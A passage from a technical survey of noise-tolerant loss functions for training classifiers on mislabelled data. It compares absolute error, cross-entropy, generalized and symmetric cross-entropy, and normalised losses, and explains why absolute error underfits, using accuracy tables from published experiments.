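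With two classes, changing the measure of error can remove the condition. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, consider the balanced error, which gives both classes equal weight however common they are. If 80% of the examples labelled positive really are positive, and 30% of those labelled negative are too, then under a symmetric loss the balanced risk on these labels is a constant plus 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 times the clean balanced risk. Both risks therefore have the same minimiser, even if no classifier is perfect. They prove the same for ranking positives above negatives. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) has a related result for reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. There, a symmetric loss keeps the minimiser unchanged even when the two possible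 choices have different error rates.

### A convex symmetric loss must be linear

Convex losses are easy to minimise with linear models, but symmetry excludes nearly all of them. With two classes, let v be the model's score, positive for one class and negative for the other. Let φ(v) be the loss when the recorded label is the positive class, and φ(−v) the loss when it is the negative class. Symmetry requires φ(v) + φ(−v) = C, or φ(v) = C − φ(−v). If φ is convex, the right-hand side is concave, so φ is both convex and concave and must be a straight line. A straight line falls below zero somewhere unless it is flat, so a convex symmetric loss can be non-negative only if it is constant. The loss 1 − p is linear in p, the probability the model gives the recorded label, but the softmax makes it non-convex in the logits.

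van Rooyen and colleagues proposed the straight line 1 − v for the positive class and 1 + v for the negative one. They call it the unhinged loss, because it is the well-known hinge loss, max(0, 1 − v), without the cut-off at zero. Every example pulls on the score with the same force, however well the model already fits it. The loss has no minimum unless something limits the size of the scores, such as a penalty on the weights.

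Lemire Paquin and colleagues derive a version for K classes by subtracting from cross-entropy its average over all labels. Cross-entropy is −z_y, where z_y is the logit of the recorded label, plus a term that is the same for every label. The subtraction cancels that term and leaves −z_y plus the mean of the logits. They prove that, up to scaling and a constant, this is the only convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike and never increases with z_y. (The same subtraction turns squared error on the probabilities into a multiple of 1 − p.) To keep the loss finite, they rescale the logit vector to a fixed length. With 40% symmetric noise, training with this loss reached 86.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 59.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 69.7% and 47.8% for cross-entropy.

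The best-known negative result on convex losses is in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010). Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules, and many boosting algorithms choose the weights by minimising a convex loss that falls towards zero as the score for the recorded label rises. One such loss is the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. Long and Servedio prove that for any such loss and any noise rate between 0 and 50%, there is a data set of four examples that a linear classifier can label perfectly, but on which the minimiser of the noisy risk gets two wrong. Neither stopping training early nor limiting the total size of the weights prevents this.

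The four examples are all positive and lie at (1, 0), at (γ, 5γ) and twice at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small number. With the logistic loss and 10% noise, the ideal score for each example is 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9. If γ = 0.01, giving the last three that score using only the first coordinate would require a weight of 220. The example at (1, 0) would then also score 220, causing a huge loss whenever its label is wrong. The loss is instead lowest with weights of about 2.3 and 18.8. The second weight raises the score of (0.01, 0.05) to 0.96 but lowers that of (0.01, −0.01) to −0.16, so the model misclassifies both copies of the latter.

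The failure depends on the linear model as well as on the loss. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, prove that a boosting algorithm with the same kind of convex loss learns the right classifier on these data at any noise level if it builds decision trees or several other kinds of model. A tree can treat each of the three points separately, so fitting one does not worsen the fit to another. Some convex losses tolerate noise even with a linear model. Manwani and Sastry show that squared error tolerates symmetric noise in this case, because the noise multiplies all the best weights by 1 − 2η and leaves the sign of every score unchanged. Squared error is not a symmetric loss, so symmetry is sufficient but not necessary for noise tolerance.

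A loss can tolerate label noise and still produce an inaccurate classifier. Long and Servedio (*The perils of being unhinged*, 2021) constructed clean data that a line separates perfectly but on which the unhinged loss gives 50% error. When the size of the weights is limited, the unhinged solution points towards the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. A few examples far from the boundary can dominate that average and leave half the data on the wrong side. Noise makes the result no worse, so the loss still meets the definition of noise tolerance. Long and Servedio add that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

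### Asymmetric losses

*Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) replaced symmetry with a weaker condition. Suppose the possible recorded labels of an input have probabilities w₁, …, w_K, and the true label has the largest. A loss is asymmetric for these probabilities if the prediction that minimises the expected loss, Σ w_k·L(f(x), k), gives the true class a probability of 1. The name refers to this preference for the most probable label, not to asymmetric (class-conditional) noise. Every symmetric loss meets the condition.

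The loss exp(−p/a), where p is the predicted probability of the given label, can tolerate wrong labels without being symmetric. It is convex in p, and its slope is exp(1/a) times as steep at p = 0 as at p = 1. Moving probability from a wrong class to the true one therefore always lowers the expected loss if the true label is at least exp(1/a) times as likely as any wrong one. With ten classes and 80% symmetric noise, the true label has a probability of 20% and each wrong label 8.9%, a ratio of 2.25, so a must be at least 1.23. With 40% noise the ratio is 13.5, and a = 0.39 is enough. Cross-entropy never meets this condition when every label is possible, because its slope is infinite at p = 0.

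Under the weaker condition, Zhou and colleagues' theorem requires a network that can make the best prediction at every input, whereas the theorem for symmetric losses under symmetric noise holds for any model. But their theorem also covers class-conditional and input-dependent noise, as long as the true label remains the most likely one. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) criticises earlier losses that meet the weaker condition for having many settings to tune and for underfitting easily, and derives simpler ones from the same condition.

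### The first experiments with deep networks

Ghosh and colleagues tested absolute error on two image collections and four text collections. They corrupted only the training labels, used a different small network for most of the data sets and averaged six runs. For class-conditional noise, they drew a random transition matrix in which the correct label stayed the most common in every class. IMDb, a set of film reviews, has only two classes, so they halved its noise rates to 15% and 30%. The table gives accuracy on clean test data.

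| Data set | Loss | Clean | 30% symmetric | 60% symmetric | Class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Cross-entropy | 99.4% | 91.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| MNIST (digits) | Absolute error | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.0% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Cross-entropy | 78.1% | 56.0% | 30.8% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Absolute error | 78.1% | 70.1% | 53.3% | 61.4% |
| RCV1 (news, 50 topics) | Cross-entropy | 91.3% | 87.4% | 79.1% | 74.2% |
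| RCV1 (news, 50 topics) | Absolute error | 87.3% | 86.9% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| Reuters newswire (46 topics) | Cross-entropy | 78.4% | 69.1% | 46.7% | 49.7% |
| Reuters newswire (46 topics) | Absolute error | 80.8% | 75.5% | 63.6% | 65.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups (20 topics) | Cross-entropy | 80.1% | 75.7% | 64.4% | 56.3% |
| 20 Newsgroups (20 topics) | Absolute error | 78.9% | 77.5% | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | Cross-entropy | 88.1% | 77.3% | 64.7% | 78.6% |
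| IMDb (film reviews) | Absolute error | 88.1% | 85.0% | 73.5% | 83.8% |

Absolute error did better than cross-entropy in every noisy setting except RCV1 with 30% noise, where it was half a percentage point behind. Squared error did almost as well on MNIST, with 97.7% accuracy at 60% noise, but on the Reuters newswire data its accuracy fell to 40.8%, below cross-entropy's.

On MNIST and RCV1, training with absolute error lost only about one percentage point of accuracy at 60% symmetric noise, as the theorem would suggest, but on CIFAR-10 it lost 25 points. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the lowest achievable risk on CIFAR-10 was large or that there was too little data. The first explanation cannot be enough, because the theorem for symmetric noise holds whatever the lowest risk is. The remaining possible explanations are the limited data and the training itself.

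### Finite data and imperfect training

The theorem concerns the minimiser of the expected loss, which averages over all the noisy labels each input could receive. A real training set usually has only one label per image, so a network can bring the loss to zero by memorising every label, including the wrong ones, as in regression. With 40% of the labels wrong, a perfect classifier would have an average absolute error of 0.4 on the training set, compared with zero for the network that memorised them.

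Ghosh and colleagues prove a finite-sample result for models whose capacity to fit arbitrary labels is small compared with the number of examples. The extra error due to limited data is at most ε/(1 − ηK/(K − 1)), where ε shrinks as the data set grows. With K = 10 classes, this bound is 1.8ε at a noise rate η of 40% and 9ε at 80%. For a network that can fit a whole training set of random labels, ε is too large for the bound to be useful.

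The theorem alone also does not explain why absolute error did so much better than cross-entropy on MNIST. With unlimited data, a flexible enough network trained with either loss would pick the right class under symmetric noise. With a finite training set, both losses reach their lowest value when the network has memorised every label. The difference probably comes from what the network learns before training stops. Under absolute error, a label with a very low predicted probability has a small gradient weight, so the network fits wrong labels more slowly.

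Correct labels can also have low probabilities, and training may then end far from the minimum that the theorem describes. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% class-conditional noise and got 58.7% accuracy with absolute error, against 75.4% with cross-entropy, although the correct label was still the most common in every class. Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap, 56.3% against 74.7%, with one of their asymmetric losses, and they attribute it to underfitting. On CIFAR-100 with no added noise, Lemire Paquin and colleagues measured 16.7% for absolute error and 77.3% for cross-entropy.

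## Why noise-tolerant losses learn slowly

Networks trained with absolute error do badly on CIFAR-100 even when every label is correct. This is mainly because absolute error produces very small gradients when the network gives the recorded label a low probability, as it does for nearly every example at the start of training.

### The gradient weight of an unlearned label

Both losses depend only on p, the probability the model assigns to the recorded label. The gradient with respect to a logit is therefore the derivative of the loss with respect to p, multiplied by the derivative of p with respect to that logit. Under the softmax function, p rises with the recorded label's logit at the rate p(1 − p) and falls with the logit of any other class j at the rate p·p_j, where p_j is the probability of class j.

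- Cross-entropy, −log p, has slope −1/p. The gradient is −(1 − p) for the recorded label and p_j for class j.
- Absolute error, 1 − p, has slope −1. The gradient is −p(1 − p) for the recorded label and p·p_j for class j.

The gradient weight is therefore 1 − p for cross-entropy and p(1 − p) for absolute error. The absolute-error gradient is p times the cross-entropy gradient at every logit, so on a single example both losses move the parameters in the same direction, but absolute error moves them less.

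| Probability of the recorded label | Weight, cross-entropy | Weight, absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

An untrained network's output carries no information about the label, so p is about one divided by the number of classes. With ten classes, p is about 0.1 and the weights are 0.9 and 0.09. With 100 classes, p is about 0.01 and they are 0.99 and 0.0099. (A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so the factor p can be far smaller there.)

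Noise-tolerant losses give little weight to examples where p, the probability the network assigns to the given label, is low. Late in training, this reduces the influence of wrong labels. At the start, however, p is low for every CIFAR-100 image, so correctly labelled images also get little weight. A loss that depends only on p cannot produce a small gradient for a wrong label and a large one for a correct label that the network has not yet learned.

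In a simplified calculation, each training step raises only the recorded label's logit, by 0.1 times the gradient weight. Raising the label's predicted probability p from 0.1 to 0.5 then takes about 31 steps with cross-entropy and 133 with absolute error. Starting from p = 0.01, it takes about 56 and 1,080 steps, respectively.

Ghosh and colleagues warned in 2017 that training with absolute error would be slow because its gradient can quickly become tiny, and they left better optimisation methods to future work. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026), Hu and Ma still describe the loss as difficult to optimise.

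### Results on CIFAR-100

Three groups trained residual networks, a standard type of image classifier, on CIFAR-100 with both losses: Wang, Hua and colleagues (*IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning*, 2019); Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (*Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*, 2025); and Lemire Paquin and colleagues. They used symmetric label noise. Random guessing would give 1% accuracy.

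| Experiment | Cross-entropy, clean | Absolute error, clean | Cross-entropy, 40% noise | Absolute error, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 70.0% | 8.2% | 53.2% | 7.3% |
| Staats and colleagues | 75.9% | 6.8% | 46.5% | 2.5% |
| Lemire Paquin and colleagues | 77.3% | 16.7% | 47.8% | 7.3% |

Noise lowered cross-entropy's accuracy by 17 to 30 points, yet it stayed far ahead of the noise-tolerant loss. The noise-tolerant loss underfits, meaning that it fails to learn patterns that are present in the training data. In *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (Ou and Zhang, 2023), a network trained with absolute error got only 10.3% of the clean CIFAR-100 training labels right. The same network fitted 99.97% of them with cross-entropy, so it was large enough for the task. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, test accuracy was almost the same, at 91.9% with absolute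 error and 93.0% with cross-entropy.

A network can resist label noise and still underfit. Wang and colleagues trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong. With cross-entropy, it fitted 75.0% of the wrong labels and 96.2% of the correct ones. With absolute error, it fitted only 8.1% of the wrong labels, but also only 74.3% of the correct ones. Test accuracy was 66.9% with absolute error and 63.3% with cross-entropy, so failing to learn correct labels cancelled most of the benefit of not fitting wrong ones.

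The number of classes does not explain every failure. Clothing1M has only 14 classes, and Wang and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, but training with absolute error reached only 39.7% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for cross-entropy.

### Shifting the logits into the useful range

Staats and colleagues examined how much an untrained network's outputs overlap with the range in which a loss has a useful gradient. With standard random starting weights, each logit roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, regardless of the number of classes. But the useful range moves as classes are added, because each new class adds a term to the softmax denominator.

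For absolute error, the gradient weight peaks at p = 0.5, where the recorded label's exponentiated logit equals the sum of the other classes' exponentiated logits. That takes a logit of about 2.7 with ten classes, 5.1 with 100 and 7.4 with 1,000. The last is more than seven standard deviations above the average starting value. Staats and colleagues plotted the average gradient against the recorded label's logit and found a large overlap with the starting distribution of logits for ten classes, much less for 100 and almost none for 1,000.

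One remedy, the logit bias, adds a constant ε to the recorded label's logit before the softmax during training. The constant is set so that p, the probability the network assigns to the recorded label, starts at 0.15 on average whatever the number of classes. This requires an ε of 0.5 for ten classes, 3.0 for 100 and 5.2 for 1,000. With 100 classes, the bias raises the starting gradient weight from about 0.01 to more than 0.1. The label is unknown at test time, so the network runs without the bias.

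On clean CIFAR-100 labels, the bias raised the accuracy of absolute error from 6.8% to 76.5%, slightly above cross-entropy's 75.9%. With 40% noise, it reached only 44.2%, a little below cross-entropy, because the network now fitted wrong labels too. A smaller bias of 1.5 gave 74.8% on clean labels and 55.7% with 40% noise. The bias thus balances learning speed against noise tolerance, and Staats and colleagues acknowledge that their formula tends to set it too high. These goals conflicted less on CIFAR-10, where the bias is small. Accuracy there rose from 84.9% to 91.3% on clean labels and from 74.1% to 87.3% with 40% noise.

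A further experiment used WebVision, a collection of more than a million web images in 1,000 classes with naturally noisy labels. Three other robust losses, with settings that earlier work had chosen for at most 100 classes, reached between 1% and 13% accuracy. Absolute error with a fixed bias of 5.2 reached 58.7%, compared with 62.5% for cross-entropy. Training with the fixed bias left the network with little confidence in the correct class once the bias was removed for testing. Lowering the bias in stages from 5.2 to 2.3 during training, and repeating that cycle, raised accuracy to 62.7%.

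### Networks that start out favouring one class

The estimate p ≈ 1/K is an average, and a particular untrained network can be far from it. Some networks give almost all the probability to one or a few classes, nearly regardless of the image, which is called initial guessing bias. *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) reports a severe case in a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10. Before training, the network gave one class an average probability close to 1 and the other nine close to 0.

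They compared cross-entropy with two losses designed for wrong labels. Piecewise-zero loss equals cross-entropy when p, the model's probability for the recorded label, is above a cutoff, here 0.1. Otherwise it is zero, so examples below the cutoff have no effect on training. Blurry loss is −p^γ·log p. With γ = 0.7, the value used here, its gradient lowers p whenever p is below 0.24.

With all three losses, the average probabilities moved towards 0.1 within the first few batches. Cross-entropy then raised accuracy on every class. Blurry loss did the same more slowly, even though most examples began in the range where it trains the network away from their labels. Pellegrino and colleagues suggest that the few examples with a high p can improve the predictions for other classes too. Under piecewise-zero loss, the favoured class stayed just above the cutoff and supplied almost all the gradient,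 so the network kept classifying that class perfectly and the other nine poorly.

This was a deliberately hard test for piecewise-zero loss. Its designers normally train with cross-entropy for some epochs first, and the cutoff of 0.1 equals the probability that an even guess gives each of ten classes. The comparison did not include absolute error. The weight for absolute error never reaches zero for p between 0 and 1, so training should not get stuck in quite this way. But that weight is close to zero for the nine classes with almost no probability, where cross-entropy's weight is close to 1.

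### Which examples absolute error favours

Absolute error gives the most weight to examples on which the network is uncertain. Earlier work had concluded that it treats all examples equally, since its slope in p, the probability the network assigns to the given label, is always −1. Wang and colleagues objected that training changes p only through the logits, where an example's weight is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. Cross-entropy instead gives the most weight to examples with the lowest p, many of which have wrong labels.

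*IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* gives a sound account of noise tolerance, but its explanation of underfitting is weaker. The paper argues that the weights vary too little between examples for the informative ones to stand out. For values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance of the weights is 0.09 for absolute error and 0.33 for cross-entropy. The paper's improved loss, IMAE, replaces the weight with exp(T·p(1 − p)), where a larger T makes the weights more unequal.

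With IMAE at T = 8, the 56-layer network on noisy CIFAR-10 fitted 93.1% of the correct labels and 6.5% of the wrong ones, and test accuracy rose from 66.9% to 81.5%. On clean CIFAR-100 it reached 69.2%, close to cross-entropy's 70.0%. For clean CIFAR-10 labels, Wang and colleagues set T to 0.5, which makes the weights almost equal, with a variance of only 0.002. The network still fitted 99.8% of the training labels, compared with 96.1% under absolute error, so greater variance cannot explain why IMAE reduced the underfitting. A more likely reason is that IMAE gives an example with p near zero a weight of about 1, while absolute error gives it almost none.

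### Robust losses as an implicit curriculum

A curriculum is a schedule that changes how much each example counts during training. Ou and Zhang show that many robust losses contain one implicitly. If a loss depends only on p, the probability the network assigns to the recorded label, then each example's gradient is a weight times a direction that is the same for all such losses. The weight depends on the log-odds of the recorded label, log(p/(1 − p)), so it changes as the network learns.

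Under absolute error, an example's weight follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks at log-odds of zero. Most examples start to the left of the peak. The log-odds of correctly labelled examples rise faster because their gradients agree with one another, and as these examples approach the peak, they gain weight and their log-odds rise faster still. As the network learns the true pattern, the log-odds of wrongly labelled examples fall and their weight shrinks. Cross-entropy counteracts this process because an example loses weight as its log-odds rise.

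Ou and Zhang measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by dividing the average weight of correctly labelled examples by that of wrongly labelled ones. Under symmetric noise, the ratio was between 3.2 and 3.6 for absolute error and between 0.4 and 0.8 for cross-entropy. On human labels with 40% errors, it was 1.3 for absolute error and 0.5 for cross-entropy. Absolute error had a much smaller advantage on these realistic mistakes, but its accuracy was still only 10 points lower than with clean labels, while that of cross-entropy was 29 points lower.

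With 100 classes, the examples start so far to the left that the process barely begins. Ou and Zhang tried two ways of reshaping the curve. Shifting it adds a constant to the log-odds, which is mathematically the same as a logit bias. The constant they used for clean CIFAR-100, about 3.1, almost matches the 3.0 that Staats and colleagues calculated, and it raised accuracy to about 69%. Stretching the curve multiplies the log-odds by a number below 1, and this worked better:

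| CIFAR-100 labels | Absolute error | Absolute error, stretched |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.7% | 71.0% |
| 40% symmetric noise | 1.3% | 60.6% |
| Human labels, 40% wrong | 2.1% | 54.7% |

Ou and Zhang attribute the difference to the right-hand side of the curve. After a shift, an example's weight fades sooner as the network's prediction for it improves, so the network may stop learning from correctly labelled examples too early. They tuned both changes separately for each type and rate of noise, which is harder to do when the noise is unknown.

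These repairs can also break the symmetry that guarantees noise tolerance, which requires the loss summed over all labels to be the same for every prediction. With two classes and a shift of 3, that sum is about 0.09 when the model gives both classes equal probability and close to 1 when its prediction is confident.

A symmetric loss can also underfit because its gradients start large but shrink quickly as the network improves. This happens with normalised cross-entropy, which divides cross-entropy by its sum over all labels. Normalised cross-entropy reached 29.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 in Ou and Zhang's tests.

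### Longer training and other learning rates

Raising the learning rate by a constant factor cannot compensate for a weight that changes with p. At the start of training on CIFAR-100, the gradient of absolute error is about 100 times too small. If the learning rate were multiplied by 100, an example with p = 0.01 would get the same step as under cross-entropy at the ordinary rate. But at p = 0.5 the step would be 50 times as large as cross-entropy's, and training could become unstable.

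Experiments show that rescaling the weights or tuning the learning rate does not fully solve the problem. Wang and colleagues report that multiplying the weights by a constant did not work. Ou and Zhang measured 3.7% accuracy for absolute error on clean CIFAR-100, even after rescaling the weights of every loss to a maximum of 1, which multiplies those of absolute error by four. Staats and colleagues trained a fully connected network on clean CIFAR-10 labels at nine learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.05. The best accuracy was 49.9% for absolute error, at a rate of 0.0008, and 55.7% for cross-entropy, at 0.001. At 0.005, absolute error fell to 22.8% while cross-entropy still reached 55.0%. With a logit bias, absolute error reached 55.1% at its best rate.

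The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, makes more difference. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, absolute error scored 39.3% with plain gradient descent and 64.7% with momentum, which accumulates past gradients. With Adam, which enlarges steps when recent gradients have been small, it scored 68.2% at the best of three settings. IMAE scored 75.5% with the same settings, so Adam did not remove the whole gap. Adam adjusts the step for each parameter, not for each example, so it cannot restore the balance between examples within a batch.

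Multiplying the loss by a large constant can work if p stays within a narrow range. Lemire Paquin and colleagues multiply absolute error by the number of classes, mix it with the linear unhinged loss and rescale the logit vector to length 1. With 100 classes, p then cannot exceed 0.03, so the gradient never becomes very large. Networks trained with this mixture, α-MAE, reached 74.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 and 65.9% with 40% noise. The mixture is still symmetric, which shows that symmetry alone does not make a network underfit.

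Ou and Zhang found that, with absolute error, examples with tiny starting weights barely improve before the usual schedules reduce the learning rate towards zero. Longer training should help in principle, because the gradient is small but not zero. But when they kept the rate constant for longer on MNIST with symmetric noise, the network trained with absolute error eventually fitted the wrong labels as well.

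Starting from a better point has a similar effect. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) trained small networks on noisy labels with cross-entropy for 500 epochs, then switched to absolute error. These networks fitted wrong labels and reached a lower training loss under absolute error than networks trained with absolute error from a random start. The latter had therefore not reached the minimum, and part of their apparent noise tolerance came from incomplete training.

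## Losses that trade noise tolerance for learning speed

When a network assigns a low probability p to an example's recorded label, either the label is wrong or the network has not yet learned the example. Cross-entropy gives such examples almost the maximum gradient weight, while absolute error gives them almost none. Most robust losses since 2018 lie between the two. They need to give these examples enough weight for the network to learn correct labels, but not enough for it to memorise wrong ones.

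### Generalized and symmetric cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, measured how slowly absolute error learns. On clean CIFAR-100 labels, its best test accuracy in 2,000 epochs was 38.3%. Cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. They proposed generalized cross-entropy:

(1 − p^q)/q, with 0 < q ≤ 1.

The generalized cross-entropy loss, (1 − p^q)/q, equals the absolute error, 1 − p, at q = 1 and approaches cross-entropy, −log p, as q approaches zero. Its gradient weight is p^q(1 − p), which is p^q times that of cross-entropy. With the usual setting, q = 0.7, the weight at p = 0.01 is 0.039, about four times that of absolute error and one twenty-fifth that of cross-entropy. At p = 0.9 the weight is 0.093, and all three losses have nearly the same weight.

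The loss is only approximately symmetric when q is below 1. With ten classes and q = 0.7, its sum over all labels stays between 11.4 and 12.9. Zhang and Sabuncu use these limits to bound the harm from symmetric noise. At a noise rate of 40%, minimising the noisy risk gives a clean risk at most 0.11 above the minimum. At 80%, the bound is 1.14, which is nearly useless because the loss cannot exceed 1.43.

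One parameter controls both learning speed and noise tolerance. With 1,000 classes, an untrained network starts at p ≈ 0.001, where the weight is only 0.008. Later in training, wrong labels still have some weight, and Hu and Ma found that accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose quickly and then stalled or fell under several kinds of noise. Zhang and Sabuncu also propose a truncated loss that is constant when p is below a threshold, so examples below the threshold have no effect on training. Their threshold of 0.5 would exclude nearly every example at the start, so they alternate between choosing which examples to keep and training on them. The best threshold depends on the noise rate.

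Symmetric cross-entropy (2019) adds a robust term, reverse cross-entropy, to cross-entropy. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the prediction and the label, giving −Σ p_k log t_k, where t_k is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for every other class. Since log 0 is negative infinity, the loss replaces it with a constant such as −6, and the term becomes 6(1 − p). The whole loss is −α log p + 6β(1 − p), and its gradient weight is (1 − p)(α + 6βp).

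The word "symmetric" in the loss's name refers to swapping the prediction and the label. The loss lacks the symmetry that makes absolute error noise-tolerant, because its cross-entropy term, summed over all possible labels, still varies with the prediction. That term also gives a wrong label a weight of about α, no matter how low a probability the network assigns to it.

### Clipping gradients and logits

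Ordinary gradient clipping shortens a batch's gradient when it exceeds a set length. This scales down the contributions of correctly and incorrectly labelled examples by the same factor, so it cannot favour the correct ones. In *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, Kurucu, Kumbasar and colleagues (2025) clipped gradients this way in all their experiments, and accuracy with cross-entropy still fell to 38.7% on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric label noise.

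Another approach is to limit the slope of the loss for each example. If the slope of −log p is capped at τ in magnitude, the loss becomes a straight line below p = 1/τ. The gradient weight there is τp(1 − p), a multiple of the weight for absolute error. Above 1/τ, the weight is the same as for cross-entropy. The best τ again depends on the noise. Optimized gradient clipping (2025) adjusts the limit during training, based on an estimate of how much of the gradient comes from wrong labels.

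LogitClip (2023) shortens the logit vector when its length exceeds a limit. No two logits can then differ by more than √2 times that limit, which bounds the cross-entropy. But the weight at the clipped logits is still 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the label, so the weight is large when the network gives the label a low probability.

### Variation-bounded and fractional losses

*Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* compares losses by their variation ratio, the largest slope in p divided by the smallest. The ratio is 1 for absolute error and infinite for cross-entropy. If a loss's variation ratio is at most the probability of the true label divided by that of the most common wrong label, the loss meets the asymmetric condition, so its ideal prediction is the true class. One of the paper's losses is variation cross-entropy, −log(p + a), which has a variation ratio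 of (1 + a)/a and a gradient weight of p(1 − p)/(p + a).

The required value of a depends heavily on the type of noise. With 100 classes and 40% symmetric noise, the true label is 148.5 times as likely as any wrong one, so a = 0.007 is enough, and the weight at p = 0.01 is about 0.6. If all the wrong labels of a class go to one neighbouring class instead, the true label is only 1.5 times as likely as that wrong one, so a must be at least 2, and the weight at p = 0.01 falls to 0.005. A value of a that is safe against such concentrated errors therefore brings back most of the slow learning of absolute error.

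The paper also objects that generalized cross-entropy overemphasises wrong labels because its slope in p grows without limit as p approaches zero. The slope does grow, but the gradient weight, p^q(1 − p), falls to zero. The objection applies better to symmetric cross-entropy, whose gradient weight does not fall to zero.

Kurucu and colleagues try to avoid choosing a parameter in advance. Their fractional classification loss is

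(−log p)^(1−μ)/Γ(2 − μ) + (1 − p),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. At μ = 0 this is cross-entropy plus absolute error, and at μ = 1 it is absolute error plus a constant. Training adjusts μ once per epoch, after the first five, by gradient descent on the same loss. Raising μ lowers the loss on badly fitted examples but raises it on well-fitted ones, so μ does not run off to an extreme. At μ = 0.5, examples with p below about 0.35 push μ up and the others push it down.

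On CIFAR-10, μ approached 1 when 60% or 80% of the labels were wrong. On clean labels it rose at first, when p was low for almost every example, and then fell towards zero. Correct but hard examples also push μ up, so the method cannot separate noise from difficulty. If the network memorises the wrong labels, they start to push μ down, towards cross-entropy. With 60% noise, μ rose too slowly when it started at 0 or 0.25, so Kurucu and colleagues recommend starting at 0.5. They did not test the method on human labels. Training took 1.37 times as long as with cross-entropy.

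The table compares gradient weights for illustrative settings. Multiplying a loss by a constant scales all its weights by the same factor, so the relative sizes of the weights within each row matter more than their absolute values.

| Loss | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Absolute error | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.09 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.0016 | 0.039 | 0.093 |
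| Symmetric cross-entropy, α = 0.1, β = 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Cross-entropy with slope limit τ = 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.10 |
| Variation cross-entropy, a = 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Fractional loss, μ = 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

### Normalised losses and their partners

Dividing any positive loss by its sum over all labels makes it symmetric, because the results always add up to 1. For cross-entropy, let S be the sum of −log p_k over all K classes. Normalised cross-entropy is (−log p)/S, and its gradient weight is (1 − p)/S + (−log p)(Kp − 1)/S².

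As the network becomes confident in any class, the other probabilities approach zero, so S grows and the gradient shrinks. With ten classes, normalised cross-entropy has a weight of 0.039 in an untrained network and 0.003 when the recorded label has a probability of 0.9 and the rest is spread evenly. Absolute error has a weight of 0.09 in both cases. The shrinking gradient causes the underfitting on CIFAR-100 described earlier.

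Active-passive losses (2020) combine two symmetric losses, and the sum is symmetric too. An "active" loss, such as normalised cross-entropy, raises the probability p of the recorded label. A "passive" loss, such as absolute or reverse cross-entropy, also explicitly lowers the probabilities of other classes. The distinction depends partly on how the formula is written, since absolute error summed over all classes equals 2(1 − p). The pairing probably helps because absolute error has its largest weight at p = 0.5, where the weight of normalised cross-entropy is falling. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, *Variation-Bounded Loss* reports 20.3% accuracy for normalised cross-entropy alone and 58.3% with reverse cross-entropy added. Combining the losses adds a second coefficient to choose.

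Active negative losses (2023) use a different passive term. It replaces −log p with A + log p, where A is the largest value that cross-entropy is allowed to reach, and normalises the result:

1 − (A + log p)/Σ_k (A + log p_k).

This term is also symmetric, but its gradient doesn't fade in the same way. If A is 16.1, which corresponds to a minimum probability of one in ten million, the weight rises from 0.0065 in an untrained ten-class network to 0.0096 at p = 0.9. As a result, well-fitted examples, most of which have correct labels, keep influencing training.

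Part of the reported advantage may come from regularisation. Lemire Paquin and colleagues point out that the original experiments tuned an extra regularisation parameter for active negative losses but did not tune weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, for the competing losses. After tuning weight decay for every loss, they measured 69.7% accuracy for cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, compared with 58.5% in *Variation-Bounded Loss*. The active negative loss was still more accurate, at 87.3%.

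### New ways to use the other classes

Three designs from 2026 also use the probabilities of classes other than the recorded one. Lemire Paquin and colleagues subtract from generalized cross-entropy its average over all labels, which gives

−p^q/q + (1/K) Σ_k p_k^q/q.

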